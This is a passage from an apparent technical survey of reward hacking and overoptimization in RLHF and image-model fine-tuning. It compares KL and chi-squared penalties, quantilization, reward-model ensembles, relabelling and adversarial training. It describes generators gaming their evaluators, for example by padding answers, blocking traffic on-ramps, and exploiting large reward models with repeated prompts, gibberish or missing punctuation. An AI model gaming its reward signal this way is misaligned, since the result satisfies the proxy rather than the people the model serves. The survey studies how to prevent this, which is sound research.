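Later tests confirm that the penalty can prevent a collapse. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model against a small reward model and scored its responses with a larger one. The gold reward was 16.37 for the base generator, 9.16 after training without a penalty, and 16.81 with the best KL weight. These figures don't show whether stopping the unpenalized run earlier would have worked as well.

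The image experiments by Han and colleagues suggest that a penalty may do more than early stopping. When they added a KL term to FlowDPO, the OCR score at the usual guidance weight rose from 0.70 to 0.92 and GenEval from 0.46 to 0.62. The penalized generator did better both on the property it was trained for and on one it wasn't. Early stopping could match these scores only if the unpenalized run had reached similar ones before getting worse.

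### Quantilization

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed a limit on how much more likely any output can become. She was concerned about agents whose instructions omit something important, such as one told to trade for profit but not to avoid crashing the stock market. *When to use quantilization* explains that a q-quantilizer ranks the base distribution's outputs by proxy reward and returns a random one from the top fraction q.

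Every output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other output becomes impossible. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the base generator.

With q = 0.01, the multiplier is 100. Suppose one base output in a million does 1,000 points of damage. The expected damage is 0.001 points under the base generator and at most 0.1 under the quantilizer, even if the evaluator gives the harmful outputs its highest scores. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base generator is log 100, or 4.6 nats. A generator constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats could produce the harmful outputs 38% of the time, for an expected damage of 380 points.

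The same cap applies to best-of-100, and the regressional gap remains. In the normal-noise example, best-of-100's output averages 2.80 in proxy reward and 2.24 in gold reward. The quantilizer does slightly better, averaging 2.98 and 2.38, because 37% of the time none of best-of-100's draws comes from the top 1%.

Quantilization defends well against extremal failures among rare outputs. In Garrabrant's example of normally distributed points inside a circle, the top 1% of points average a gold reward of about 2.0, whereas the gold reward of best-of-n tends to zero as n grows. Quantilization also avoids causal Goodhart in the strict sense, because it selects among existing outputs without padding them.

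The guarantee is much weaker for faults that are already common. With q = 0.01, any behaviour that makes up more than 1% of the base generator's outputs could fill the whole selection. *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption of low base-rate costs by arguing that a teacher may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That seems plausible for a human demonstrator, but less so for a language model that often flatters its users.

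Limiting harm also does not guarantee any benefit. With the heavy-tailed error P(Z > t) = t⁻², for instance, the top 1% of outputs have an average gold reward of only 0.2. The cap also multiplies across decisions, so an agent that quantilizes each of ten successive decisions at q = 0.01 can make some sequences 10²⁰ times as likely. The rule therefore needs to apply to whole plans rather than to each decision separately.

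### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared (χ²) penalty discourages large increases in probability during training instead of forbidding them. The divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the average of π(y) / π₀(y) over outputs y drawn from π, minus 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, and removing the logarithm greatly increases the penalty on rare outputs. The table gives the divergence when a generator raises the frequency of one kind of output to 1%.

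| Frequency under the base generator | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.22 | 100 million |

The χ² divergence also limits the damage that an evaluator's error can do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π₀ to π can raise the average error by at most

√χ² · (standard deviation of the error under the base generator).

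The χ² inequality also limits the increase in average error when errors are heavy-tailed, provided their variance is finite. For example, if P(Z > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1, the standard deviation is 0.87, and a χ² divergence of 0.01 can raise the average error by at most 0.09. A KL divergence of 0.01 would allow an arbitrarily large increase. If the tail is t⁻² instead, the variance is infinite, and the χ² inequality gives no limit either.

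Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL penalties are too weak. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best generator under a KL penalty with weight β can make an output up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as before. Adding a χ² term lowers this limit to the order of 1 + R/β. For R/β = 10, the limit falls from roughly 22,000 to roughly 11.

χPO changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard algorithm for training on preference pairs without a separate evaluator. It replaces log z, where z is the ratio of new to old probability, with z + log z. The number of comparisons χPO needs to come within ε of another generator's gold reward is proportional to C/ε², where C is one plus that generator's χ² divergence from the base. Matching a quantilizer with q = 0.01, for which C is 100, therefore takes about 100 times as many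 comparisons as matching the base generator. With DPO, the number depends instead on the worst-covered generator that training could produce.

The theorem holds only if the rewards are bounded, the model can represent the optimal generator, and both responses in every labelled pair come from the base generator. The last condition makes distance from the base generator coincide with distance from the labelled data, so the guarantee no longer holds if a developer reuses older labels. The best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

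The idea also didn't transfer well to an image-style generator. Han and colleagues tested χPO on the curved surface where FlowDPO had failed. With the weakest tie to the base generator, 92.7% of outputs had the preferred horizontal position but none were on the surface, nearly the same result as FlowDPO. This is probably because both methods used reconstruction errors in place of probabilities there, while the theory requires true probability ratios.

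### Correlated proxies

The χ² divergence also links the penalty's strength to the evaluator's quality. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the gold reward is r > 0 under the base generator. They say reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the gold reward below the base generator's. A gold reward that has fallen from its peak but is still above the base generator's does not count.

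They proved that

gain in gold reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base generator. The reasoning is short. The standardized proxy equals r times the standardized gold reward plus a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the average of that remainder can rise.

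Suppose a generator gains 0.8 standard deviations of proxy reward at a χ² divergence of 1. If r = 0.9, the gold reward has risen by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If r = 0.5, the bound is −0.13, so the gold reward might have fallen. The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so the penalty is stronger when the evaluator is less accurate.

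The bound requires that the new generator only do things the base generator sometimes does. Off the base generator's manifold, the proxy and the gold reward can differ by any amount without affecting r, and the theorem gives no guarantee there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still builds on this framework.

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing occupancy measures, which record how often an agent visits each combination of state and action. The usual penalty compares only the agent's choices in each state, but small changes in those choices can lead to very different states. For example, if a controller for diabetes patients gives slightly less insulin each time to save money, the patients' glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

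The table gives the median gold reward over five runs for the penalties on several tasks. "Choices" means a penalty on the action in each state, and "occupancy" means a penalty on states and actions together. The two are equivalent for chat responses.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chat responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
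| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ², choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| χ², occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

For glucose, nearly all the improvement comes from penalizing occupancy, and replacing KL with χ² adds little. On chat responses, the advantage of χ² (0.13) is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). The table also uses the penalty weight that gave each method its highest gold reward, a choice a developer in a real project could not make. Occupancy divergences can't be calculated exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate them, and its estimates may be unreliable in states it has rarely seen. As Kwa and colleagues point out, penalizing occupancy also doesn't fix KL's weakness with heavy-tailed errors.

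In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. The unpenalized policy raised it by blocking motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. This is close to causal Goodhart, because the policy raised the average without improving people's journeys. The penalty prevents this because human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on a ramp. A limit on movement can therefore stop a causal failure if the intervention is unusual enough.

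### Anchoring images to the manifold

ThermoDPO, the remedy that Han and colleagues propose for manifold drift, adds a tie to preferred images. During training, the generator sees partly noised copies of a preferred and a rejected image and predicts how to restore each. Let ℓ be the squared error of its prediction for the preferred image, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be how much the errors for the preferred and the rejected image exceed those of the base generator. The noise level t runs from 0 for a finished image to 1 for pure noise. The version they tested minimizes

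τ · log[1 + e^((Δ₁ − Δ₂)/τ) + e^((1 − t)² · ℓ/τ)],

where the temperature τ controls the balance between preference and anchoring.

FlowDPO has only the first exponential, which rewards bad restorations of rejected images. The second exponential, the anchor, stays large unless the generator restores preferred images well. At very low temperatures, the anchor usually dominates and the anchored method approaches rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains on the preferred images and ignores the rejected ones.

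The next table gives results on the curved surface for the best setting of each method. StrictScore is the average of the last two shares.

| Method | Preferred position | On the surface | Both | StrictScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% | 0.629 |
| FlowDPO with KL | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% | 0.666 |
| FlowDPO with RFT | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% | 0.857 |
| RFT alone | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% | 0.858 |
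| ThermoDPO | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% | 0.899 |

ThermoDPO scores best, but RFT alone achieves most of its improvement over FlowDPO. Adding FlowDPO's preference loss to RFT brought no benefit.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ThermoDPO raised the OCR score by 47.5% and the average of four measures by 16.0%. The fourth measure, UniReward, is another learned evaluator of image quality.

| Method, at guidance weight 4.5 | OCR | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
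|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO with KL | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| RFT alone | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

ThermoDPO leads on the average because of OCR, the property that the training pairs rewarded. Its average gain on the other three measures is 5.5%, versus 9.0% for RFT. The KL penalty raised OCR more than ThermoDPO did and kept the other scores close to the base generator's, but Han and colleagues report that its images looked noticeably worse. People who compared images for 30 prompts generally preferred ThermoDPO's visual quality. None of these measures shows directly whether the images stayed on the manifold.

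The theory doesn't settle that question either. Han and colleagues prove that an earlier version of the loss is, on each training example, at least the squared distance from the restored preferred image to the data manifold. The proof relies on the preferred image lying on the manifold, so an output close to that image must be close to the manifold. RFT has the same guarantee for the same reason.

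The bound applies only to restorations of noised training images. When a user requests an image, the model starts from pure noise, with no preferred image to restore, so the bound does not limit what it generates. Han and colleagues state that the bound is "not a distribution-level guarantee".

### What goes wrong on the manifold anyway

Even with a perfect anchor, the generator could still find many of the evaluator's errors, because an anchor doesn't make the evaluator more accurate on familiar outputs. On the concentric spheres, for example, every error lay on the manifold.

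Regressional Goodhart is the clearest case of a problem that limiting the generator's movement doesn't fix. In the normal-noise example, the gold reward makes up the same share of any gain in score at every penalty weight, so a stronger KL penalty narrows the gap between score and gold reward only by lowering the gold reward as well.

Limits on movement do not remove causal effects when the intervention looks ordinary. In the padding example, adding half a point of padding to every answer moves the generator only 0.5 nats and keeps the answers on the manifold, so an anchor would not prevent it.

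A KL penalty does somewhat better here because it penalizes movement less in directions where the base generator already varies a lot. At the optimum, the generator adds only a quarter of a point of padding for each point of informativeness, instead of a full point. But once the generator has no more information to add, the penalty can only limit the padding.

Adversarial selection may involve even less movement to penalize. If the developer's base distribution consists of answers from the company that promotes its own product, a generator that stays close to that distribution preserves the company's selection.

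### Slower learning and lost outputs

Limits on movement also prevent some real improvement. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured this loss for image generators and tried to reduce it. They argue that a penalty is useful only on images whose scores are wrong, and that penalizing every image slows training for no benefit.

GARDO ranks each batch of images by the evaluator it optimizes against and by two others, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. It applies the KL penalty only to images that rank much higher with the first evaluator than with the other two, about 10% of the batch. It also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. To preserve variety, it gives extra weight to above-average images that differ from the rest of their group.

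He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on OCR for 600 steps and on GenEval for 2,000. They did not use HPSv3 in training.

| Method | OCR after OCR training | HPSv3 | GenEval after GenEval training | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
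| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The ordinary penalty preserved the HPSv3 score but reduced the gain on GenEval from 0.31 to 0.18. GARDO avoided that reduction, but after GenEval training its HPSv3 score was below the base generator's, so some of the damage remained. The GARDO paper also reports aesthetic and ImageReward scores as unseen measures, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO used the same two models to decide which images to penalize.

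A penalty can rule out good outputs, as a counting task shows. He and colleagues trained generators to draw one to nine objects, then asked them for ten. The base generator drew ten correctly 1% of the time. After training, accuracy was 9% with a strong KL penalty, 27% with a weak one, 28% with none, and 38% with GARDO. Likewise, in the straight-line example, a KL penalty would rule out the better outputs beyond x = 1 if the base generator never produced them.

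GARDO gets past such limits by resetting the reference model, which removes any fixed bound on how far the generator can move. If outputs are normally distributed with constant variance, a threshold of one nat allows the mean to move 1.4 standard deviations between resets. After ten such moves in the same direction, it could be 14 standard deviations, or 100 nats, from the original generator. If all three evaluators overrate outputs with the same fault, the gate does not flag them, and the resets let the generator keep moving towards that fault.

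## What do changes to the evaluator fix?

Limiting the generator's movement leaves the evaluator's errors in place. A developer can instead try to reduce them, or at least correct for them. The correction that takes the least work reinterprets the scores without retraining anything.

### Shrinking the scores

If the evaluator's error is independent, normally distributed noise, a developer can replace each score with the gold reward it predicts. As with retraining on such outputs, this makes the scores accurate on average, but best-of-n still picks the same output. Under a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by 0.8, the fraction in the normal-noise example, has the same effect as raising the penalty weight by 25%.

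When the noise differs between outputs, shrinkage can reverse a ranking. Suppose the gold reward has mean zero and variance 1. An answer on an unfamiliar topic scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and an answer on a familiar topic scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. The predicted gold rewards are

3 · 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.5 and 2 · 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6,

so the developer should prefer the answer with the lower score.

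If half of the base generator's outputs have the larger noise variance and half the smaller, the top 1% by raw score have an average gold reward of 1.92, and more than 80% of them come from the noisier half. Selecting the top 1% by shrunken score instead raises the average to 2.21 and reduces the noisier half's share to less than 20%.

With heavy-tailed noise, the right correction varies with the score rather than being a fixed multiple. In the earlier example with an error tail of t⁻², outputs with extreme scores are barely better than average, so a developer who knew the shape of the tail would choose an output with a moderately high score over one with an extreme score.

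Shrinkage thus addresses regressional Goodhart only to the extent that the developer knows how noisy each score is. Gao and colleagues' formula uses a single noise variance for all outputs. Shrinkage does not fix extremal failures like the straight-line evaluator's, because x = 10 still outscores x = 5 when every score is shrunk by the same factor.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of evaluators trained for the same task, and the spread of their scores provides an estimate of the noise at each output. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. Mean optimization averages them. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses

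mean − λ · variance,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty differs from shrinkage, which raises uncertain scores that are below average. If the ensemble's variance matched the noise variances of 1 and 0.25 in the two-answer example, the penalty would reverse the ranking only for λ above 1.33.

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 overoptimization experiment with open models. They trained five evaluators, each with 44 million parameters, on identical data, varying only the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

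With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold reward over single evaluators by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization without noticeably lowering the gold reward, whereas a single evaluator needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the reward substantially.

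Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as an evaluator. On data like the training data, the 25 evaluators were almost equally accurate. For example, the standard deviation of accuracy on summaries was below one percentage point at every model size. Yet two evaluators from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

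This is what one would expect if the labels constrain scores on familiar outputs and leave scores on other outputs to chance. It also implies that an ensemble needs members with different pretraining. On a summarization task, best-of-n outputs beat the base generator's outputs 90% of the time when chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained evaluators, 87.3% when chosen by an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% when chosen by a single evaluator. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared their pretraining.

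Combining scores from different evaluators also requires a common zero. Preference pairs determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so each evaluator can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for that prompt. The lowest score across evaluators then means little. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

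### Why shared errors survive

If a fraction s of the error variance is common to all k members, averaging reduces the variance to

Var(Z) · [s + (1 − s)/k].

If each ensemble member's error has a variance of 0.25 and half of that variance is shared, averaging five members reduces it to 0.15, and adding more members can't reduce it below 0.125. The spread of the members' scores reflects only the part that isn't shared, so it doesn't reflect a mistake that all members make.

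Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the evaluators scored quality, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers when the evaluators scored factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad outputs but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

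An optimizer that uses evaluator gradients can find an exploit that the ensemble doesn't flag, even when the evaluators' errors are independent. The earlier evaluator had a slope of 1 along the manifold and a combined slope of 5 across 10,000 directions off it. Five such evaluators with different seeds would have off-manifold slopes of the same size in nearly perpendicular directions, so their average would have an off-manifold slope of 5/√5, or 2.24. An optimizer that moves an output a fixed distance would still get 83% of its score gain from leaving the manifold, compared with 96% for a single evaluator. In the off-manifold direction where the average rises fastest, all five scores rise at almost the same rate, so taking the lowest score or penalizing the variance makes almost no difference there.

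Ensembles reduce regressional error and the off-manifold errors that depend on the random seed. They don't fix causal failures when every member has learned the same misleading feature from the data. They also can't detect a regime change that isn't reflected in any of the labels.

### Later uncertainty penalties

Three years after the first experiments, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the three rules for combining scores from one formula. They treat the reward r of an output as uncertain and replace it with

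−β · log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average runs over the ensemble. As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues propose using the weight of the KL penalty as β, which would remove the need to tune λ, though they acknowledge that the two weights need not be equal.

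For example, suppose four evaluators give an output a score of 3 and a fifth gives it −1. The mean is 2.2.

| β | Full formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −4.20 |

At a β of 0.25, the approximation is far below the lowest evaluator score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%.

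The theory does not settle whether uncertainty should lower a score. The same paper derives a second formula, with both minus signs removed, from a Bayesian model in which the evaluator's errors are not a special concern. At β = 1, this formula gives the example output a score of 2.78, which is above the mean. The pessimistic version follows only if one assumes the worst plausible reward matters. Hahami and colleagues also stress that either formula is only as good as its uncertainty estimate.

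An experiment in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* suggests that disagreement between evaluators is informative mainly off the manifold. On the base generator's ordinary responses, the disagreement between two evaluators correlated at only −0.05 with the gold reward, so penalizing it there would mostly add noise. On responses from a generator trained to attack one of the evaluators, the correlation was −0.70. This correlation is probably stronger partly because the attack looked for responses that the other evaluator scored low.

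Other recent methods define uncertainty differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where ensemble members disagree and where human annotators disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes an output whose internal features lie in directions that rarely vary among the base generator's responses. This penalty addresses the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified, because it grows with distance from those responses even if every evaluator would agree on the score. But like a KL penalty, it can miss outputs that are ordinary for the generator and unfamiliar to the evaluator.

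Compute also limits ensembles, since every member has to score every output. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute, including several small scoring layers on one shared network, lightweight adapters, and a single evaluator made by averaging the parameters of several. In one comparison it cites, adapters were more effective against reward hacking than separate scoring layers. In all these designs, the members share most of a network, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they also share more errors.

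Conservative training in one stage can also worsen reward hacking in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that first learned from fixed preference data and then continued training online against an ensemble of three evaluators. Holding the generator closer to its reference model in the first stage amplified reward hacking in the second.

### Larger evaluators and more labels

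A developer can try to reduce the evaluator's errors instead of estimating them. When Gao and colleagues increased the evaluator's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β, the constant that measures how strongly the gold-reward curve bends, fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the size. Under reinforcement learning, α stayed constant, and small changes in β move the curve's peak a long way because it is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With an invented α of 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 3.1.

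Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β with evaluator size as greater robustness to extremal Goodhart. This is plausible when extremal Goodhart comes from model insufficiency, but not when it comes from a change in regime outside the evaluator's data. In best-of-n, α also changed with evaluator size, so a larger evaluator may help with more than one Goodhart variant.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, evaluators of every size were little better than chance. Above it, all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons raised gold reward substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons did not raise it. The experiment also gave weak evidence that two evaluators with the same validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Raychev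 and colleagues' later results count against extending that rule to evaluators of different kinds, because their reasoning evaluators were more accurate on human stories but led to lower peaks.

Larger evaluators can be combined into ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still improved the gold reward when the evaluator had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the generator.

### Repeated relabelling

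Labels are most useful on the outputs that further optimization will lead the generator to produce, but developers can only collect them once the generator produces those outputs. In repeated relabelling, developers optimize the generator for a while, have people compare its new outputs, retrain the evaluator, and start again.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. Suppose the generator covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new evaluator for each. Every round then adds

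(d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)],

and k rounds add up to

d · (α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single round is β · d · log k, and it comes entirely from the β term. The α term, which Gao and colleagues associate with regressional Goodhart, does not change, because each new evaluator has its own frozen errors and the generator loses the same fraction to them in every round.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. For normally distributed outputs, the distances add up if every round moves the average in the same direction. If the moves were perpendicular, the KL divergences would add up instead of their square roots. The formula also can't hold for very large k, because its infinite slope at d = 0 would then imply unlimited improvement over any distance.

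The same argument applied to the best-of-n formula gives a total of αd − βd²/k. Using two rounds instead of one removes half of the original loss from overoptimization, a third round removes another sixth of it, and a fourth removes another twelfth. With the logarithmic formula, the gain from each added round shrinks more slowly, and the fourth round adds about 40% as much as the second.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter generator, 70-million-parameter evaluators and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added preferences for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first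 three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues also found that training each new evaluator on all the comparisons so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage must come from more data, since the last evaluator had four times as many comparisons as the first. But evaluators trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first-round evaluator, with no more data, so where the labels are collected matters as well as how many there are.

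The generator's starting point had a large effect. Restarting from the base generator in every round worked most reliably. When the generator continued from its previous version, it did not recover from early overoptimization, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This complicates the comparison with Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that the generator keeps moving away from the base generator in short stages. But the most successful runs covered the whole distance again in each round with a better evaluator. The early gains and later flattening are consistent with diminishing returns, but they don't test the log k formula.

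Relabelling is the most general remedy for extremal failures because nobody has to predict what will go wrong. Once the generator has produced examples, new labels can reveal a change in regime, a missing feature or a leftover slope. They also help with causal failures if the new outputs include padded answers that raters mark down. However, relabelling always comes after the exploit, and the retrained evaluator can have new faults just outside the range the new labels cover, as the retraining test showed.

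### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training speeds up this cycle by searching for exploits on purpose. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trains a generator to produce responses that the target evaluator scores above the average for the base generator's responses to the same prompt, and that a second evaluator scores as low as possible. A filter keeps only responses on which the evaluators disagree far more than on ordinary ones. The developer then adds about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an above-average ordinary response marked as better than one that passed the filter, and trains a new evaluator from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

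The attacks exposed serious faults in large evaluators. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to texts without punctuation. People judged the attacking response worse than the ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of sampled pairs, respectively. The exploits did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, so they probably come from accidents of training rather than shared preferences.

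A generator optimized against the repaired evaluator kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one optimized against an ordinary evaluator. In the experiment with a gold model, the highest gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that gold reward declined later and less. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding far more than 1,000 attacking responses made the results worse, perhaps because the responses were too similar to one another. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

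Adv-RM avoids paying for human labels by assuming that a response is bad if one evaluator scores it high and another scores it very low. This assumption can fail for real improvements. In the straight-line example, outputs at x = 4 are better than any in the labelled range, but two quadratics fitted to different noisy labels could disagree about them, and the method might then train the evaluator to reject them.

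The filter also restricts the search to unfamiliar outputs. The training data therefore excludes errors on which both evaluators agree, as the paper acknowledges, and errors on outputs with ordinary levels of disagreement. The result may resemble that for Xiao and colleagues' image classifiers, where adversarial training fixed many off-manifold errors but left most on-manifold ones. Adv-RM thus mainly addresses off-manifold exploitation.

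### Conservative objective models

A related method lowers the evaluator's scores for designs that gradient ascent would reach. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to designing proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials from fixed records of past experiments. The evaluator predicts a measured property of a design, and an optimizer changes the design to raise the prediction.

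During training, their method starts from recorded designs, takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current evaluator, and adds the following term to the usual prediction error:

α · (average score at the points reached − average score on the recorded designs).

Minimizing this term lowers the evaluator's scores for designs the optimizer would reach and raises them for designs in the data. The constant α (unrelated to the one in the overoptimization formulas) sets how strong this effect is. The evaluator still overrates unfamiliar designs if α is too small, and the optimizer can't move away from the recorded designs if it is too large.

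In the two-dimensional evaluator with a leftover slope, suppose x₁ has mean zero and variance 1 on the labelled line, the ascent moves each point by s times the slope, and each training update treats the points reached as fixed. The weight on x₂ then shrinks to zero, because shrinking it adds no prediction error on the labelled data. The weight on x₁ settles at 1/(1 + αs), which is 0.8 if αs = 0.25. The method therefore removes the reward for leaving the line and slightly shrinks the reward for moving along it. The evaluator doesn't learn that leaving the line is harmful, because the labels still contain no evidence about that.

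Trabucco and colleagues claim that, under several assumptions, the evaluator does not overestimate designs close to the data manifold. The evaluator must also be flexible enough to lower its predictions away from the data without distorting them near it. A straight line fitted between x = 0 and x = 1 cannot bend downwards beyond x = 1, so the extra term can only flatten the whole line. Even with its slope halved to 0.45, the line would predict 4.7 at x = 10, where the gold reward is zero.

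The method performed best on four of seven design tasks and beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall. The final optimization used the same number of gradient steps as the search during training, so it stayed in the region where training had lowered the scores. A reinforcement learning run of thousands of steps would leave that region unless the developer kept updating the evaluator.

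### Flattened rewards

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, leave the evaluator's parameters alone and change the score that the image generator receives. They replace an image's score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around it, which they approximate by

r(x − ρ · ∇r / |∇r|),

where r is the evaluator's score, x is the image and ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. In other words, they move the image a distance ρ in the direction that lowers its score fastest and evaluate it there. A high score that survives this move does not depend on a faint, finely tuned pattern of pixels. They make a similar worst-case change to the generator's parameters at each update.

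To test whether steep scores indicate exploitation, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of DRaFT against the preference model HPSv2. Throughout the run they measured sharpness, meaning how far the score drops within the neighbourhood. Sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, which also predict human preferences and may share faults with HPSv2. The correlations also come from different stages of the same training run. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, so the result doesn't establish that sharpness caused the decline in PickScore and ImageReward.

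The next table shows the effect of flattening on HPSv2's own test prompts for two methods that use evaluator gradients, AlignProp and ReFL.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

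AlignProp alone raised the HPS score but lowered PickScore, a typical sign of exploitation. With flattening, both scores rose. But HPS was also much higher than without flattening, so part of the benefit may come from more effective optimization rather than fewer exploits. A comparison at equal HPS scores would help separate the two. AlignProp with flattening still scored below ordinary ReFL on all three measures. For another method, DRTune, the flattened ImageReward score is 0.903 in the paper's text but 1.452 in its table. A study with 17 people supports the improvement, though Kim and Sim acknowledge that it lacks the statistical power for firm conclusions.

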